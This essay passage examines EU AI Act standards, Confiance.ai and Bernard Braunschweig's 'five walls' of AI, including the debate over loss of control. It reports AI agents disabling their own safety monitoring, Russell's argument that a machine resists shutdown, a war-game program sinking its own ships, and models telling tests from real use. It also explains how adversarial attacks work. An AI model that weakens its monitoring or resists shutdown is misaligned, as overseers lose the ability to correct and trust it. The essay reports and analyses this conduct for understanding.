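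Harmonised standards are supposed to provide the details. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. Experts join the joint committee, JTC 21, through their national standards bodies, and the national delegations vote on the drafts. The Commission then checks each finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Following a cited standard, unlike holding a private label, creates a legal presumption that a system meets the requirements the standard covers, and it is up to the authorities to prove otherwise.

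The Commission requested standards in ten areas in May 2023, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August. Partly because of this, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), dated 8 July 2026, which postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For cars and aircraft, the requirements take effect mainly through those industries' own safety laws.

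Only one of the harmonised standards, EN 18286, was in place by October 2026. It sets requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, records that the standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Providers do not yet have a harmonised standard for robustness, the property that Renault's noise tests measured.

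### Who writes the standards

In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory accuses large technology companies of dominating the standards work. It used mostly LinkedIn to identify 143 people involved in JTC 21, and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, while only 9% came from civil society. Euronews (2025) reported from the same study that the corporate share of France's national committee was 56%.

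The sample is incomplete, since the Commission said the committee had more than 200 experts. The figures are also better evidence that industry in general dominated the committee than that American technology giants did. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, and roughly one in ten of everyone identified came from US firms. But headcounts can understate influence, because a multinational can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made similar arguments and turned out to have the same line manager.

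In a dispute over quality management, US technology companies pushed for the EU to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, according to an expert quoted in the report. The Commission found that the standard treated risk mainly as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The dispute delayed the work that led to EN 18286 by more than a year.

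The Commission defends the process by saying that standards this technical need input from industry, that civil society is better represented than in other areas of product safety, and that Commission officials attend the meetings and review the results. Standards also give companies, especially those without large legal departments, a clearer way to comply. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation objects to private organisations deciding questions of fundamental rights, but she accepts that putting every technical detail into the law would make it even more complex.

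This is a good case for letting engineers decide how to measure robustness to blur, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much bias a recruitment system may have. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to settle such legal and political questions. CAPE-OPEN's vendors also drafted much of their own standard, but their customers sat on the steering committee and would have noticed if it failed. Job applicants have no comparable seat in JTC 21. Confiance.ai has a similar problem, because it contributes to work on AI Act standards and its members include companies that will have to follow them.

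Outsiders also have trouble checking who argued for what, since CEN and CENELEC don't publish JTC 21's membership or minutes. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry after a complaint about this, and on 27 November 2026 she called for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

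## What does he say about AI's limits, generative AI and catastrophic risk?

Confiance.ai dealt with only some of the problems that Braunschweig, its scientific coordinator, thought AI faced. In an April talk, *The five walls of Artificial Intelligence*, Braunschweig (2022) described five obstacles that the field was fast approaching: trust, energy, safety, human interaction and inhumanity. He warned that any one of them could halt AI's progress and bring on a third "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest. He dated the first two winters to the 1970s and the 1990s. Both followed unmet promises, first in areas such as machine translation and later with expert systems, which applied hand-written rules.

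The idea seems to be his own. In the talk he wrote of "what I call the five walls", and the 2022 Confiance.ai paper with Gelin and Terrier repeats the passage almost word for word, changing "I" to "we". He wrote about the walls again in 2023 in the French foresight journal Futuribles. The danger he describes is mainly to AI itself, and the talk was to end with ways to avoid "a fatal outcome for AI". He gave no probability or date for a new AI winter.

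### Trust and safety

Braunschweig and colleagues say that people will reject an AI system they don't trust. Renault's weld classifier is an example. If enough industrial projects were rejected, companies would have little reason to pay for more. But consumers may behave differently. Braunschweig and Ghallab pointed out in 2021 that millions of people can adopt a convenient service without seeing its drawbacks.

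The safety wall is mostly about cybersecurity. The French word *sécurité* can mean either safety or security, which may explain the label, and by 2025 Braunschweig was calling this wall "(cyber)security". His main evidence is the adversarial attack, in which someone makes small changes to an input to change the output greatly. The 2022 paper mentions a stop sign that a program failed to recognise once it had stickers on it, and a photograph of a panda that a neural network classified as a gibbon after researchers added faint noise.

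Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who published the panda example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), also explained why such attacks work. A simple classifier might multiply each of an image's 150,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. If random noise moves every pixel value up or down by 0.007, which nobody would notice, the effects mostly cancel and the total typically shifts by about 0.03. An attacker who knows the weights can choose each direction so that every change pushes the total the same way, shifting it by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000, or 10.5. The three researchers argued that neural networks, though more complicated, behave enough like this classifier to have the same weakness. A classifier can therefore pass noise tests like those on Renault's welds and still be easy to attack.

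Attackers can also plant misleading examples in the training data. But some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened without an attacker. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Fortune, 2026). Days later, ABC News described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Braunschweig was right that safety would remain unsolved, but so far this has not halted AI's progress. OpenAI had a stronger model by November.

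### Energy

For the energy wall, Braunschweig and his co-authors cite an estimate that training one large language model, including a search for the best network design, used as much energy as five cars over their lifetimes. The estimate comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which compared carbon emissions rather than energy. The paper put the total at about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly all of it from the search, in which a program tries thousands of designs. Training the large standard version of the model once emitted less than 100 kilograms.

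The estimate was also far too high. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues calculated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that the search had emitted 3.2 tonnes, about 88 times less. Several of them worked at Google, which had run the search. Google had tested the designs on a much smaller task than Strubell and colleagues assumed, which accounts for a factor of nearly 19. Its more efficient chips and data centre account for most of the rest. This correction came out a year before Braunschweig's talk.

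His other source, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), is stronger. It concludes that computing needs would soon put important milestones out of reach if trends continued. In its theoretical argument, halving a model's error takes at least four times as much data. Because the model also has to grow with the data, a network four times as large must process four times as many examples, which takes at least sixteen times as much computation.

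Companies have so far paid for such increases, and energy has made progress expensive but has not stopped it. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate it rises about sixteenfold in three years. Growth has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, but chip sales alone can't show whether electricity is the reason. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the computing equipment at the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, about the output of one of France's smaller nuclear reactors. The "five cars" figure is a poor guide to the emissions from a training run, but the concern about AI's total energy use looks better founded now than it did in 2022.

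### Working with people

The interaction wall concerns misunderstandings between people and machines. Braunschweig and colleagues write that an ambiguous request might lead a system to supply the wrong medicine or target a friendly vehicle. They also quote carmakers' safety guidance that designers should allow for drivers' psychology, so that people understand the situation and don't accidentally misuse the system.

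In his slides *The five walls of AI, five years later*, Braunschweig (2025) distinguishes four kinds of interaction: dialogue, solving problems together, sharing a space with robots, and sharing a task with a robot as a teammate. He notes the arrival of natural-language interfaces with an exclamation mark, but then cautions his audience, giving the example of Level 4 driving, in which a car drives itself under stated conditions without relying on a person to take over. Talking to a chatbot involves only the first kind of interaction, while a self-driving car must also predict what a cyclist or a police officer will do.

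Self-driving cars have progressed faster than Inria expected. The 2021 edition of its white paper quotes Fawzi Nashashibi, who led its team on autonomous vehicles, as saying that fully autonomous cars would not appear until 2040, and then only in suburbs and in city trials. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles. Its cars are Level 4 rather than fully autonomous because they keep to areas the company has mapped, but they carry passengers through city traffic.

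### What "inhumanity" means

Braunschweig uses "inhumanity" to mean only that machines are not human. The 2022 paper lists three things that people have naturally and AI systems lacked: common sense, causal reasoning, and what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2. System 2 is the slow, deliberate thinking someone uses to multiply 17 by 24, whereas System 1 is the fast, automatic thinking they use to read a word.

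Causal reasoning matters because a program that learns from data finds correlations, which may be a bad guide to what to change. Suppose a machine overheats on 20% of days, and staff switch on a fan only on those days. Even with the fan, 10% of parts made on hot days are faulty, compared with 2% on cool days. The data link the fan with a 10% fault rate, so a naive program might recommend leaving it off. If staff ran the fan every day, and it did no harm on cool days, the rate would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. Statisticians write the 10% as P(fault | fan) and the 3.6% as P(fault | do(fan)). To get from the first to the second, the program must take into account that heat causes both the faults and the use of the fan.

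Braunschweig and colleagues called these issues crucial but thought they needed long-term research, so Confiance.ai did not address them. By 2025 he had softened the claim, writing in his slides that language models seem to produce causal reasoning and do learn notions of common sense, "but not like us".

Later results have weakened the 2022 version. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts the player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The evidence is even better for slow, deliberate thought. In October, OpenAI's AI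 refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a computer-checked proof.

The claim that AI is "not like us" holds up better, partly because it is so hard to disprove. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) makes it more concrete with 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Most of the errors came from visual perception. The 86% figure matters more for a safety-critical system, and it suggests that AI's differences from people are more a problem of reliability than a barrier to its progress.

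### ChatGPT and generative AI

Inria's 2021 white paper already noted that systems built on transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, could converse with people on any subject. It also discussed networks that generate realistic images, music and deepfakes. The paper said, admittedly to be provocative, that artificial intelligence does not exist.

Braunschweig (2023) published *Les cinq murs de l'intelligence artificielle* in Futuribles a few months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The journal's abstract calls recent progress impressive but adds that a totally autonomous and perfect AI is still science fiction. That wording is signed "S.D." and credited to the publisher, so it is not evidence of what Braunschweig thinks. The abstract does attribute the five walls to him, along with some proposed remedies: better network architectures, closer work between disciplines, and combining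 numerical models with symbolic ones, which use explicit rules and logic. He had recommended something similar to parliament in 2017. The computer-checked proof of 2026 is arguably an example of this combination, since a learned model found the argument and a program based on formal logic verified each step.

Braunschweig's clearest comments on generative AI are in his 2025 slides, which list hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and weak robustness among the unsolved problems of trust. Under security, he says that old issues such as deepfakes, adversarial attacks and the theft of models and data remain. Generative AI has added new ones in intellectual property, privacy and harmful content. His list does not include loss of human control, though he ends by asking his audience whether AI faces any other wall.

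### What Inria's white papers say about danger

The 2016 white paper that Braunschweig coordinated has a short chapter called "The debates about AI". It uses a long quotation from Wikipedia to introduce the technological singularity, the idea that machines might improve themselves repeatedly until people could no longer understand or control them. The chapter associates the idea's supporters with transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, but does not examine their argument. It also mentions the more concrete dangers of autonomous weapons, stock-market crashes caused by high-speed trading, loss of privacy and unemployment. Some of the white paper's contributors had signed the 2015 open letter calling for a ban on weapons that operate beyond human control.

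On loss of control, the chapter relies on a 2015 article by the AI researchers Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz. As the white paper relays it, the risk deserved only moderate attention because it was not critical in the foreseeable future. Five nearer risks deserved more:

- bugs in software
- cyberattacks
- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a system follows an instruction literally and misses what the person wanted
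- poor handovers between people and machines
- economic gains that go only to a few

The white paper calls this an interesting answer but doesn't adopt it as Inria's position. Another passage in the chapter warns that if developers make optimisation and performance their only goals, the result could be large-scale disasters in which "tireless and shameless artificial agents" manipulate and abuse their users.

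The 2021 edition, published under Braunschweig's name, keeps both passages and adds that such dangers raise questions of governance and regulation. It also refers readers to *Slaughterbots*, Stuart Russell's video about autonomous weapons. The main addition is a set of questions under seven headings: trust, data governance, employment, human oversight, bias, privacy and security, and sustainability. Four of the five later walls are already recognisable in these questions, all except inhumanity. One question under human oversight is how people can regain control when a system meets a situation outside what they delegated to it. This is close to the issue of loss of control, but the contributors left the 2015 judgement on that issue unchanged.

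Braunschweig did not raise the subject in his parliamentary testimony of January 2017 either. He called learning about causes indispensable for predictive systems, and mentioned Inria's ethics committees. He said the greatest challenge was strategic rather than technical, and that France should make AI a priority and find at least €1 billion, a figure estimated by Inria, from public and private sources over ten years.

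The next speaker, David Sadek, told a story directly relevant to the dispute over control. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, the US Defense Department once used a naval battle program for training that kept winning. Its users found that it was sinking its own damaged ships because they had set it to maximise the fleet's speed, and damaged ships slowed the fleet down.

### The dispute over loss of control

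Russell thinks stories like Sadek's describe the central danger. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argues that a machine pursuing a fixed objective will resist being switched off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. A badly chosen objective has worse consequences when the machine is more capable.

His remedy is to make machines uncertain about what people want. In one of his examples, a robot is considering a hotel booking whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot instead waits and lets the owner switch it off when the plan is bad, the average rises to 18 (0.6 × 30), because there is a 60% chance that the value is positive, averaging 30, and otherwise the result is zero. The robot therefore gains by leaving the owner in charge, whereas a robot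 that was certain of its objective would not.

Braunschweig and colleagues mention Russell's book in a single sentence and say that they treat compatibility between people and machines differently, under the interaction wall. They are mainly concerned with whether people and machines understand each other. Russell worries that a machine may have the wrong objective, which would remain a problem even if communication were perfect.

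He also rejects the argument that it is too early to work on distant risks, pointing out that nobody would say this about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years. Near and distant risks are not clearly separate, because the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, which Dietterich and Horvitz list as a near risk, is the same mechanism that Russell expects to cause loss of control.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and over 100 experts helped to write, is more cautious than Russell. It found in February that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was and that existing systems lacked the capabilities for it. It also found that those capabilities were improving and that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes dangerous behaviour harder to detect in advance. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring came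 to light eight months later. They interfered with one means of keeping human control, though they did not escape it. The 2015 judgement of "moderate attention" is hard to defend as advice for 2026.

Braunschweig does not appear to have published a view on whether AI could cause a global catastrophe, or an answer to Russell. Someone on his side could reply that four of the five nearer risks are engineering or social problems that people can work on today, and that testing, monitoring and independent certification would also help with more powerful systems. They could add that Russell's robot is still a theoretical model, while factories already have tools for checking a classifier. This is a good reply for a system with a narrow job, such as a camera that inspects welds, because engineers can define its operational design domain. Nobody has shown how to define one for an agent that writes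 software and uses the internet, and such an agent may be able to tamper with the monitor meant to stop it.
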